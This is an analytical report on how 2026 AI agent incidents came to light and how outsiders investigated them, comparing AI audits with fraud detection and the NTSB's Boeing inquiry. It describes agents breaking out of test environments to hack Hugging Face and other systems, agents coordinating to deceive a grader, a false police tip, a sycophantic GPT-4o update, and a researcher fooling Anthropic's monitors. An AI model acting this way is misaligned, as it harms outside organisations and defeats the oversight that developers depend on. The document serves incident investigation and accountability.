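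The 44 incidents of agent misbehaviour that METR documented are mainly evidence about motive. The report as a whole draws on METR's own tests of the shared models and of public ones, information from the companies, and published material such as system cards (the safety documents that developers release with new models). METR could therefore learn of misbehaviour inside a company if its own tests reproduced it, or if someone at the company had noticed and reported it. METR's executive summary does not break down the 44 incidents by source. Any count from such sources is a minimum, and it may make a company that tracks its incidents well look worse than one that doesn't.

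The companies could also leave the pilot without public notice until they approved the release of their information, so readers cannot tell whether a fifth company took part and withdrew.

METR's most direct finding about a safeguard came from a related project that a member of Anthropic's staff had proposed. A METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors its AI agents for severe misbehaviour. METR (2026) reported in its June progress report that the researcher, acting in place of an AI model, disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. However, nobody was monitoring the researcher's notes and brainstorming, which an AI model would do in writing. METR thought the software would have caught the researcher almost immediately if it had also read the notes, and that current models would therefore find the monitors very hard to defeat.

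That test found a weakness before it had caused any known harm, because someone tried to defeat the safeguard. Reading Anthropic's description of its monitors would have been much less likely to reveal the weakness.

Another safeguard fault came to light without an auditor. In its August report, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap, which it had not noticed earlier, in a classifier that screens for dangerous material. According to ai.rud.is, the disclosure led Anthropic to revise its earlier rating of the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons. METR's reviews covered sabotage, misalignment and automated research, so this gap was outside their scope.

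### How the incidents of 2026 became known

In the main incidents that developers and others disclosed in 2026, agents acted on real computer systems outside the developer's control. A dash in the table marks a date or fact not established here.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | When it became public | Who noticed first | Outside audit of that activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
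| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July, after warning signs in May and June | 16 July (Hugging Face), 21 July (OpenAI) | OpenAI saw early signs; Hugging Face first reported the break-in | None on METR's list before the attack; METR published an investigation of it on 26 August |
| Claude models broke into the systems of three organisations | From April | Late July | 30 July | Anthropic, in a search of its records | None on METR's list |
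| An early Claude Opus 4.6 broke into another outside system | January | August | 9 September | Anthropic, while gathering transcripts for METR | METR reviewed the model's sabotage risk in February and March, but not these test runs |
| Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet | – | – | 4 August | UK AI Security Institute, which ran the test | The test was itself an outside evaluation |
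| OpenAI's agents probed US government websites | Summer | – | September | –; Transluce recorded one attempted attack | None on METR's list |
| Claude sent a false tip to the police and 20 visa forms | – | – | October | –; Philadelphia police made the tip public | – |

In the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Meta said that its models had also hacked real systems during pre-release tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

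Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. By then, OpenAI had held relevant evidence for weeks. Around the end of May, an internal team saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, which responders traced to agents in a test. The staff on call decided that the test did not need to stop. OpenAI has acknowledged that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

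The failure had left a trace and the right people had looked at it, but they did not recognise how serious it was. An auditor who had read OpenAI's security alerts at the start of July, or interviewed the team that saw the agents online, would have had a fair chance of raising the alarm before the attack. METR's list includes no audit of that kind at the time. METR had published its test of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June, one day before the alert, but it had tested the model, not the environment in which OpenAI ran its cybersecurity tests. GPT-5.6 Sol was also the less important of the two models in the incident. Axios reports that the main driver was a research model that OpenAI used only internally.

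OpenAI's announcement of 21 July prompted Anthropic to check its own records. According to Willison's blog (2026), Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs and found three incidents across six of them, with four of the six runs affecting the same organisation. Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) nine days after OpenAI's announcement, and in it urged other developers to carry out similar reviews. The earliest of the three incidents had been in Anthropic's records since April.

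Six runs in 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500, so an auditor who read 1,000 of the runs at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing any of the six. A search of the whole set was far more likely to find them, but only Anthropic could run it.

To disclose quickly, Anthropic had used an AI agent in that search to find the runs in which Claude could have had internet access, and the agent missed some. Staff came across the missing transcripts in August while assembling material for METR, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

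Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to cybersecurity. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

This is a much better basis for a clean result than the first search, but four known cases are too few to give a good estimate of how many others the scan could have missed. A scan that catches only 70% of such incidents would still find all four about a quarter of the time (0.7^4 = 0.24). Anthropic also designed and ran the scan itself, and a Claude model judged the conduct of other Claude models. A backcheck, in which a second, independent party repeats the measurement, could remove much of this doubt. The second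 party might draw one random sample from the 9.2 million flagged transcripts and another from those the first scan did not flag.

Anthropic's four incidents happened because a misconfiguration had connected a supposedly closed test to the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the UK AI Security Institute, by contrast, had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and that the model then took a series of unauthorised actions. The Institute, an outside evaluator, was able to find and report this failure because it ran the test and held the records.

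The later disclosures concerned government websites. The Associated Press, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (2026), connected a pause in OpenAI's training to incidents over the summer. The Insider, a Russian-language news site drawing on Bloomberg's reporting, said the agencies involved included the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau. Transluce separately recorded a crude, unsuccessful attack on the Department of Education's site by agents it tentatively linked to OpenAI.

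Anthropic's October report covered cases it considered less serious than the earlier break-ins. In one, Claude Haiku 4.5 used a form on a police website to claim that it might have information about a murder and remembered seeing a man who fitted the description. Other agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a State Department form, and the department did not process them. Anthropic said the practical consequences were minimal. At the request of those affected, it did not name all the government sites involved. The Philadelphia police made the false tip public themselves.

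### What the pattern supports

Of the incidents whose finder is known, an outside evaluator noticed one during its own test, and Transluce recorded an attack from outside. Developers found most of the others in their own records, usually after someone else's disclosure prompted them to look. No published review of a developer's risk report was the first to reveal a break-in.

The break-ins fell outside the scope of these reviews. METR's company-wide assessment ended on 16 March. The January break-in happened before the assessment window, and the ones that began in April happened after it. METR's reviews of risk reports examined arguments about models, but all four of Anthropic's break-ins happened in cybersecurity tests that an outside partner had built. To find them, an auditor would have needed a mandate that covered the partner's test environments as well as Anthropic's own systems.

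The general warning in the *Frontier Risk Report* has proved fairly accurate. METR wrote in May that agents inside AI developers might escape human control on a small scale, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face less than two months later. But the warning was about the whole industry, so OpenAI could not have used it to work out which test environment to check.

The incidents weaken the argument that a model is safe because no major incidents are known. When METR wrote in March that Opus 4.6 had been in public use for weeks without major incidents, an early version of the model had already broken into an outside system. The break-in happened in a test, not in public use, so METR's statement was not false. But Anthropic did not learn of the break-in until August, about seven months after it happened. An auditor who counts the absence of known incidents as evidence of safety should first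 ask how quickly the developer would have noticed one. The case also supports METR's suspicion in March that Opus 4.6 had misbehaved in ways nobody had yet detected, although METR had expected minor cases.

The sample is small and skewed because it contains only failures that became public, and developers decided when to disclose most of them. If an auditor finds a problem and the developer fixes it under a confidentiality agreement, the problem may never appear in the table. Anthropic, which has several entries, ran a very large search for failures and published the results. A developer with no entries may have had fewer failures or searched less thoroughly.

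### How frauds come to light in companies

Financial auditing has a much longer record, and there too someone other than the external auditor usually finds the fraud. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, a professional body, collects cases from investigators around the world every two years. Its *Occupational Fraud 2024: A Report to the Nations* covers 1,921 cases, of which 43% were first detected through tips, 14% through internal audits and 3% through external audits. More than half of the tips came from employees.

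The 3% figure makes external auditors look worse at finding fraud than they are. Most of these cases were thefts and other abuses by staff, with a median loss of $145,000. External auditors look for errors large enough to mislead investors, and in a big company's accounts a theft of that size would be too small to do so. Many of these frauds, like the break-ins of 2026, were outside what the auditors had agreed to look for.

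Large companies whose alleged frauds could matter to investors provide a fairer test. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) studied 216 cases at big American companies between 1996 and 2004. Auditors revealed about 10% of them, employees about 17%, journalists and industry regulators about 13% each, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees financial reporting, about 7%. No single group revealed most of the cases. Dyck and colleagues attribute the pattern largely to who comes across the information in their ordinary work and who gains from revealing it.

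The point about information also applies to AI developers. At OpenAI, an internal team had seen agents on the internet weeks before the break-in. Some employees have also spoken out in public. David Robinson, who had led the writing of the safety reports for OpenAI's major launches, resigned and said that AI companies weren't being nearly careful enough, as thezvi recounts in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*. Robinson's warning was about the company's culture, so it was less specific than a typical fraud tip and harder for an auditor to check. But an auditor with a confidential channel for staff could ask what events led to such a warning.

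The percentages themselves don't apply to AI audits. People who commit fraud try to hide it from the auditor, and often falsify the records. The agents' break-ins left transcripts, which the developers seem to have overlooked rather than concealed. A developer can also use AI to search millions of transcripts, and the older fraud cases had no close equivalent. An auditor with access to the full records therefore has a better chance of finding such break-ins than the financial figures suggest. Searching transcripts helps much less with failures that leave none, such as a manager's decision to skip a test. Tips are likely to matter more for those failures.

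### Failures that audits prevent

Counting who noticed each failure first leaves out the failures that audits prevent. A company that expects an auditor to compare its accounts with its bank records has a reason to keep honest accounts, and if it does, the auditor will find nothing wrong.

Benjamin Olken (2007) measured this effect in *Monitoring Corruption*, an experiment with more than 600 Indonesian villages building roads with public money. In some villages, he raised the chance of a government audit from about 4% to 100% and told them in advance. Independent engineers estimated what each road should have cost. The share of spending that went missing was about 8 percentage points lower in the villages certain of an audit. Counting only the frauds that auditors uncovered would not have measured this benefit.

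The size of the effect cannot be applied to AI developers, whose failures in 2026 resulted more from oversights than from theft. An audit also cannot be expected to deter an AI agent in the middle of a task, but it can influence the people who set up the task. An engineer who knows that an outsider will inspect a test environment's network connections next month has a good reason to inspect them today. This works only if the engineer believes the audit will cover the test environment, and METR's list before July includes no audit devoted to one.

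Preparing for outside scrutiny has already revealed one AI incident. Anthropic discovered the January break-in because it was collecting transcripts for METR. The table correctly credits Anthropic with the discovery, but without METR's request the company might have taken longer to notice that its first search had missed part of the records.

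## What it takes to find a root cause

An auditor who works from a standard compares each of its requirements with the evidence and lists the developer's deviations. The list might include a promised test that the developer skipped, incomplete logs, or too many employees being allowed to edit a model's instructions. Every item can be correct and still be unrelated to an incident that happened the same month.

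To say that a deviation caused an incident is to claim that the incident would not have happened if the developer had met the requirement. An investigator cannot confirm this by rereading the standard, and has to list the conditions that may have contributed and find out what happens when each is absent.

Filing an incident under a category doesn't explain it either. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) repeats an example of two accidents involving the same autonomous vehicle. A database could record both as collisions with similar injuries and the same technical cause, even though unexpected braking triggered one and a misidentified stop sign triggered the other. A fix for one would probably do little to prevent the other.

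### Four levels of explanation

Investigators can explain an AI incident by how the environment was configured, how the model reasoned during the run, what its training rewarded, or what the people in charge decided. An explanation at one of these levels usually raises a question at the next.

**The environment's configuration** covers the network connections, permissions, software tools and instructions that an agent has during a run. In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, brought up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Ezell and colleagues cite a company statement that a change to Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, had directed it to give a specific response on a political topic. An investigator could test this by asking the model the same questions under the old and new prompts. If the topic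 comes up only under the new prompt, the edit is the immediate cause, though how it reached the public product is a question about management.

Replaying an agent's run is harder because a model may act differently each time it starts from the same point. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) cites an analysis of an autonomous agent that identified this as a fundamental limit on reconstruction. Investigators therefore have to compare how often a behavior occurs across repeated runs.

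Suppose an agent tries to leave its test environment in 30% of runs. The investigator changes one instruction, and the agent doesn't try to leave in any of the next ten runs. If the change had no effect, this would happen only 2.8% of the time (0.7^10), so the instruction probably mattered. But if the agent originally tried to leave in only 5% of runs, ten runs without an attempt would happen 60% of the time even if the change had no effect. The investigator would then need 59 such runs in a row to bring that figure below 5%.

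Long incidents are harder to replay repeatedly. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days in the attack on its systems. Replaying all of them dozens of times would take a lot of time and computing power, so an investigator would restart the agents from a saved point shortly before an important step. The replay also has to run in a sealed copy of the environment, and a model that recognises the copy as a test may not repeat what it did.

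**The model's reasoning.** *How to design environments for understanding model motives* describes a hypothetical case in which a developer catches a very capable model putting a security flaw into the code that monitors it. The model may have been confused, thought its instructions called for the change, or been trying to undermine oversight. The action looks the same in each case, but an attempt to undermine oversight would demand a very different response. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* argues that a bad action is therefore not enough to conclude that a model is misaligned, and that researchers who have looked closely at worrying behaviour have mostly found benign explanations. That is a reason to investigate before drawing conclusions, though findings from earlier models may not hold for later ones.

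A model's chain of thought does not always match what drives its actions, so *Model Incrimination* uses it only as a source of hypotheses about motive, which the researchers then test by changing the environment. In the case of the monitoring code, an investigator could rewrite the instructions to plainly forbid the change. If the model then leaves the code alone, it was more likely confused. If it adds the flaw only to code that will monitor the model itself, it was more likely trying to evade monitoring. *Model Incrimination* tries this method on six test environments. Nobody can check an explanation against the model's true reason, so the researchers accept one only when independent experiments support it.

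UK AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?* mentions that earlier work on why models act against their users' wishes has been criticised because researchers found the bad behaviour by searching for it. An investigation that starts from a real incident largely avoids this problem, as long as the variations it tests stay close to the original conditions.

In its account of the 2026 break-ins, Anthropic identified two recurring faults. Claude tended to disregard or misread evidence that it was on the real internet, and it was willing to take harmful actions in narrow pursuit of a task. Both faults describe how the model behaved. To find a root cause, an investigator would also have to find out why training produced a model that reasons this way.

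One test of whether training rewarded the behavior is to search the training records for similar episodes. If agents often escaped their environments during training and earned high scores when they did, training may have taught them to do it. The search can be quick once an investigator has the data. Anthropic's *Auditing Game Evaluation Results* records a game in which an AI agent searched the training data in turns 126 to 130 and later tested alternative hypotheses in turns 443 to 530.

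Finding training data that matches a behaviour doesn't prove that the data caused it, because a model can be trained on thousands of examples of something and learn little from them. The stronger test is an ablation, in which the developer retrains the model without the suspect component and checks whether the behaviour disappears. Because training involves chance, the developer should also repeat the original recipe unchanged. If the behaviour disappears in that repeat run too, its absence from the ablated model is little evidence that the component caused it.

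A developer trains a base model first and shapes its behaviour afterwards, so an ablation of the later stage can usually reuse the base model. The ablation still requires the original code and data and a great deal of computing power, which an outside investigator is unlikely to have. Realistically, the investigator would specify the experiment, the developer would run it, and the investigator would then check the code and test the resulting models.

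**Management decisions** that can cause a failure include leaving a safeguard off, releasing a model despite a warning, or assigning nobody to read alerts. Nobody can rerun a company with one decision changed, so the evidence is weaker than an experiment would provide. An investigator can work out who knew what and when from messages, alerts and minutes, then interview the people involved separately and compare their accounts with the dated records. It also helps to look for times when the same team acted on a similar warning, because whatever differed between the two cases may be the cause.

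In June 2026, for example, OpenAI's on-call staff looked at an alert about agents in a test and let the test continue. An investigator looking for the root cause would go beyond "human error" and ask whether written instructions covered such an alert, whether the staff knew that another team had seen agents online a month earlier, and whether they had the authority to halt the test.

| Level | Test that would confirm a cause | Access needed | Likely time |
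|---|---|---|---|
| Environment's configuration | Replay the run with one condition changed | The same model version, tools, settings and saved environment | Days, or longer if someone must rebuild the environment |
| Model's reasoning | Vary the situation so that different motives predict different actions | Full transcripts with the raw chain of thought, and the ability to run the model | Days to weeks |
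| What training rewarded | Search training data for similar episodes | Searchable training records and the scores each episode earned | Days, once the data are searchable |
| What training rewarded | Retrain without the suspect component | Training code, data, an earlier version of the model, computing power | Weeks or more |
| Management decisions | Compare dated records with separate staff interviews | Messages, alerts, minutes, current and former staff | Weeks |

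The times in the table are rough inferences from the work involved. Someone with no access to the developer may not get as far as the first row. Transluce's *Incident Investigations* collects reports on AI agents that left traces on the public internet. One report, from October 2026, describes what may be agents searching historical newspapers in five archives, and lists both the model and its operator as unknown.

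### Preserving the evidence

Ezell and colleagues propose a framework for generating hypotheses about an incident and deciding what information could test them. They sort possible causes into three groups.

- System factors are properties that an agent carries from one use to the next. They come from its training data and feedback, the training method, the system prompt, and the scaffolding, which is the code that connects a model to its tools.
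- Contextual factors belong to the particular use, such as a vague task, a tool with too many permissions, or a web page containing hidden malicious instructions.
- Cognitive errors are visible faults in how the agent carried out the task. The agent can overlook information, misunderstand it, choose badly or execute a good choice badly. Ezell and colleagues use the term only to classify behaviour, without assuming that agents think as people do.

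Suppose a coding agent is adding online payments to a website. It might overlook an existing function and write a duplicate. It might treat a subscription as a single charge instead of a monthly one. It might build its own form for card details when a safer ready-made one was available, or it might leave out error-handling code. For each mistake, an investigator would look for something different in the agent's instructions, tools or training.

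The framework links each kind of cause to the records that would reveal it. Records of what an agent read help identify contextual factors, and scaffolding logs help identify system factors. The model's written reasoning and actions are relevant to all three groups of causes. To reconstruct an incident, an investigator also needs the exact model version and the settings of the run, and in serious cases the scaffolding code and access to the model's internals. Ezell and colleagues want developers to include the less sensitive material in every incident report and keep the rest for investigators who ask for it.

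Ezell and colleagues apply this to EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported and Microsoft fixed. Hidden instructions in an email could make the assistant reveal confidential data. From public information, they could tell that the scaffolding had failed to filter the malicious input, but not whether the model had mistaken the hidden text for a request from its user or had identified it as malicious and complied anyway. They would need the logs and the model's reasoning to answer that, and records of what Microsoft changed to judge whether its fix was adequate.

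Such records may no longer exist when someone asks for them. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic kept users' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. Some business customers had agreements under which Anthropic and OpenAI stored nothing by default. In August 2026, Anthropic could still read the transcripts of its January break-in because they came from its own tests. If a customer's agent had done the same thing under a 30-day limit and nobody had flagged it, the evidence would probably have been gone by then.

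An agent might also tamper with the evidence. In one of Anthropic's simulations, AI agents mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened later. METR argued in October 2026 that developers should protect the tools that record agents' behaviour as carefully as their most important security systems.

The framework has no category for management failures, such as a manager ignoring a warning. Ezell and colleagues take the idea of a chain of causes from methods in fields such as aviation, where one widely used scheme has separate categories for organisational influences and unsafe supervision. Their own three categories describe the agent and its surroundings, so an investigator who followed the framework closely could explain an agent's behaviour in detail without ever asking why the company had allowed it.

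### METR's proposal for independent investigations

METR published a more demanding plan on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI said its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The plan, *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents*, divides the work into two groups of questions.

According to The Decoder, the first group concerns the extent and character of the misbehaviour. Investigators would establish which models took part, under what conditions, which safeguards were on, and how the agents' reasoning developed. They would also ask whether the agents deceived people, whether several copies of a model worked together, and whether the agents would have behaved worse in other circumstances. Transcripts cannot settle that last question because it concerns situations that did not arise, so investigators would have to create them and run the models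 in them.

The second group concerns causes. METR wants investigators to find out whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether it appeared suddenly. It also wants them to judge whether the developer's planned remedies would reliably address the cause. For example, closing an internet connection after a break-in would prevent the same break-in, but agents will probably look for another way out if training rewards them for getting around obstacles.

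To answer these questions, METR asks to be able to run every model involved and reproduce the behaviour in similar situations. It also asks for complete transcripts or working copies of the environments, interviews with staff, and permission to run classifiers over the training data. The classifiers would be language models instructed to pick out similar episodes, so that investigators could estimate how often these occurred in training. METR thinks ablations would help in the most thorough investigations. In October it called for greater access for outside experiments on unreleased models. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes METR as saying that researchers would ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would have.

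METR estimates that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests that narrower ones could establish basic facts sooner. Its inquiry into the Hugging Face attack was one of the narrower ones and included six days on OpenAI's premises. Anthropic's agreement with METR about its own break-ins initially runs for eight weeks and can be extended.

The proposal is strongest on models and their training. It would give investigators access to staff, but neither group of questions, as The Decoder reports them, covers who decided to run a test without a particular safeguard or why a team did not act on an alert. An investigation limited to those questions could find a root cause in training but miss one in management.

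### OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update

OpenAI published an unusually detailed account of a failure it had traced itself. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made the model sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on 27 April to limit the harm and began restoring the previous version the next day.

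OpenAI's first explanation of GPT-4o's sycophancy was short. On 29 April, it said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", according to an excerpt in a user forum thread, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025). Three days later, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a more complicated account.

OpenAI trains a model by scoring its answers with several reward signals, which measure qualities such as accuracy, safety and how much users like the answer. The weights of these signals determine which answers the training encourages. The April update combined several changes, including some meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. One was a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its primary reward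 signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid answer 1 point above a flattering one, and user feedback scores the flattering answer 2 points above the candid one. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the candid answer leads by 0.4 points (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2). If one change to the training moves 0.1 of the weight from the primary signal to user feedback, the candid answer still leads by 0.1 points. A second change of the same size would also be harmless by itself, but the two together bring the weights to 0.6 and 0.4. The flattering answer then leads by 0.2 points, and training starts to encourage flattery.

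OpenAI also explained why it had released the update. Its standard tests gave good results, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process. It released the update because of the users' reactions and later said this was "the wrong call".

An auditor who checked that release against OpenAI's own process might have found no deviation, since OpenAI had run its usual tests and had not required a test for sycophancy. An auditor who tested the model against the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave, could have found a deviation, because the Model Spec discourages sycophancy. Neither audit would have explained what caused the sycophancy.

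An outside investigator with access to both versions of the model could have tested parts of OpenAI's explanation. They could have put the same questions to each version and measured the difference. Running the new version with its old and revised system prompts would have shown how much the emergency fix helped. Turning memory on and off would have tested its effect on sycophancy. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect.

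Checking the claim about reward signals requires much deeper access. An investigator could score pairs of candid and flattering answers with the old and new combinations of signals and see whether the preferred answer changed. This would show whether the update had made the reward favor flattery, and it would take far less compute than retraining. OpenAI would have had to retrain the model without the thumbs-up signal, and then without other changes, to confirm that the new reward made it sycophantic. OpenAI reports no such experiment. It calls its explanation an "early assessment" and says that the changes "may have played a part". Ezell and colleagues point out that the cause was not obvious even to OpenAI, and they recommend testing such hypotheses.

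OpenAI's account of the release decision is more convincing because it embarrasses the company. But only OpenAI knows how many testers objected, how strongly, and who overruled them. An investigator could have learned this from the testers' written comments and a few interviews, probably in much less time than it takes to retrain a model.

OpenAI could act without a proven cause. Restoring the old version removed the sycophantic update whichever change was responsible, and a new test for sycophancy could detect the same fault in later models. But a developer that doesn't know which combination of changes caused the sycophancy may produce a different fault in the same way, and the new test would not measure it.

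### When several causes interact

Some safety researchers object to the term "root cause" because it suggests that an incident has a single origin that an investigator can find. The GPT-4o case supports their objection. In the numerical example, undoing either change would have kept the candid answer ahead, so neither change is more of a root cause than the other.

Suppose a third change moves another 0.1 of the weight to user feedback, making the weights 0.5 and 0.5. Removing any one of the three changes still leaves the flattering answer in the lead, so an investigator who tested them one at a time would wrongly conclude that none of them was responsible. To be certain, the investigator would have to test every combination, which means 8 versions of the model for 3 changes and 1,024 for 10.

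Investigators can accept this objection and still use the term "root cause." If a root cause is a condition whose correction would prevent the incident and others like it, an incident can have several, and sometimes one is a combination of factors. It is then useful to ask which corrections would prevent the most future incidents at a reasonable cost. For GPT-4o, a rule that OpenAI must test the combined update for sycophancy before release would have prevented the incident whichever changes caused it. Ezell and colleagues likewise describe a chain of causes that different people can break at different points. If a web page with hidden instructions hijacks an agent, the developer can filter the agent's inputs better, and the company using the agent can block the page.

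The objection still applies to reports that name only one cause. A developer has reason to prefer a cause that is easy to fix, such as a misconfigured server, over one in its training methods or management. An investigator can guard against this by reporting every condition they tested, including those that made no difference, and listing the conditions that no one could test.

### The Boeing door plug

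In the United States, different agencies handle auditing and accident investigation for civil aviation. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates and audits aircraft factories. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and makes recommendations, but does not regulate.

On 5 January 2024, a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of a Boeing 737-9 minutes after the Alaska Airlines flight left Portland, Oregon. The NTSB examined the recovered plug and concluded from the lack of damage around the bolt holes that the immediate cause was four missing bolts, which should have been securing the plug before the flight. Investigators used factory records and photographs to trace the problem to September 2023, when workers at Boeing's plant opened the plug so that others could repair rivets beside it. Boeing's procedure required a record of the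 removal, but nobody made one.

In audits before the accident, the FAA and Boeing had both recorded breaches of the procedure for removing parts, and treated them as deviations to correct. Only the accident investigation explained why the breaches kept occurring. The NTSB's 2025 final report found that the probable cause was Boeing's failure to give its workers the training, guidance and oversight they needed to follow the procedure consistently. A contributing factor was the FAA's ineffective surveillance and audit planning, which had not made Boeing deal with a repeated and systemic fault.

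The NTSB's legal powers helped. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* describes an article in which Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI point out that the agency can issue subpoenas and speak with employees, and that aircraft operators must preserve wreckage and records. Because the NTSB had custody of the plug, it could establish from physical evidence that the bolts were missing, without relying on Boeing's account. In March 2024, its chair told a Senate committee that Boeing had not supplied the names of the team that worked on door plugs, and Boeing supplied them soon afterwards. The NTSB also controls its own report. After a Boeing executive discussed non-public details of the investigation with journalists, the agency cut off the company's access to investigative information.

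Even with subpoena power, investigators cannot recover records that no longer exist. Boeing had already overwritten the security footage from the days when its workers opened the plug, and an AI investigator could face the same problem with deleted logs.

Arnold and Llerena want Congress to create a similar body for serious AI incidents. As far as they know, the only outsiders who examined the Hugging Face attack did so with OpenAI's consent. The new agency could compel documents and testimony, bring in experts such as METR, and protect some confidential information by law. It could open an investigation only under clearly defined conditions, and each investigation would be limited to the incident that prompted it.

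The power to obtain evidence would work well in AI, as it does in aviation, but investigators would have less knowledge to help them interpret that evidence. The NTSB could draw on long engineering experience of how bolts, panels and factory procedures fail. Researchers have far less experience of how a reward signal changes a model's behaviour, and Ezell and colleagues warn that regulators may lack the expertise to analyse AI incidents in depth. However, an AI investigator with the right model and environment can run an agent again and change one condition at a time, whereas the NTSB could not fly the same aircraft again with one bolt in place.

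## What outside investigators established about the 2026 incidents

METR and Redwood Research investigated the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face with OpenAI's consent and on its premises. They reconstructed in detail what the agents did and the reasons they wrote down at the time. The investigators' agreement with OpenAI excluded how training had produced the behaviour and how well the company had responded. OpenAI dealt with those questions in its own technical report, which the investigators did not see before publication.

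### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing its agents on ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. In each of its 898 tasks, an agent must break into a practice target and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it succeeded. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block such work. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone in a sealed environment, but the agents shared an internal service for installing software.

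*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) traced the attack to a request for help, which an agent that had concluded its task was impossible left for other agents on the shared service on the evening of 8 July. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on this improvised message board, and about 700 of them had joined the attack.

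The agents worked out within hours how to produce the correct flag for any task, but they did not think they could simply submit it. They had concluded from the ExploitGym paper that a scoring program would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained its flag in the wrong way. They set out to deceive that program, and attacked Hugging Face mainly in the hope of learning how the program worked. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had never put such a check in place, so submitting the flag would have been enough to pass.

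Early on 12 July, many agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped running. The investigators do not know why. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day.

### The terms of the investigation

The team consisted of Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra from METR and Ryan Greenblatt from Redwood Research. They reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July, eight days after the company disclosed its part in the attack. They spent six days on site over three visits, spoke to nine researchers in some depth, and published on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI. METR took no payment, but the team used about $400,000 in free credits for running OpenAI's models.

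The agreement listed seven questions for the investigators. Six resemble questions in the proposal METR had published the day before: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, and whether they worked together. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the nature of ExploitGym had contributed to the misbehaviour.

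The agreement did not allow the investigators to examine three topics that METR had proposed: whether the attack belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how the behaviour had arisen in training and could be corrected. It also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, the company's own investigation and its planned remedies.

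OpenAI set the investigation's period as 26 June to 13 July. It chose the first date because an agent had then gained administrator control of the software service, and the last because the final significant attack on Hugging Face took place that day. Nearly all the evidence dated from 7 July or later. Agents had been leaving each other messages during training since May, and they kept breaking into OpenAI's own systems until 19 July, but both were out of scope. The investigators saw one transcript from before 7 July, which they had asked for. It showed an agent finding an existing message board. OpenAI assured them that they were missing no critical steps between that run and the July test.

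About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI used only internally, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model after the incident and said its own researchers could not use it either. This may have been a sensible precaution, but it meant that the investigators could only study what the model had already done, and could not rerun it with one condition changed.

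### From 285 transcripts to 1,300

On their first visit, the investigators started with about 80 transcripts and an incomplete reconstruction of the message board. When they asked for more, OpenAI added about 200 transcripts and a full copy of the board, which arrived late on the last day. In a draft submitted on 1 August, the investigators wrote that they could not draw confident conclusions, partly because they did not know how OpenAI had built these datasets or how complete they were.

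The investigators then sent OpenAI a list of the data that would settle the matter. They offered to proceed without it if they could describe the gap in their report. OpenAI accepted the offer, saying it would need much more time to assemble all the data.

On the second visit, the investigators learned that OpenAI had picked the transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. To measure how much was missing, they drew 100 messages at random from the board, identified 15 that concerned Hugging Face, and looked for the writers of those 15 among their roughly 285 transcripts. They found three, and OpenAI found six after a more thorough search.

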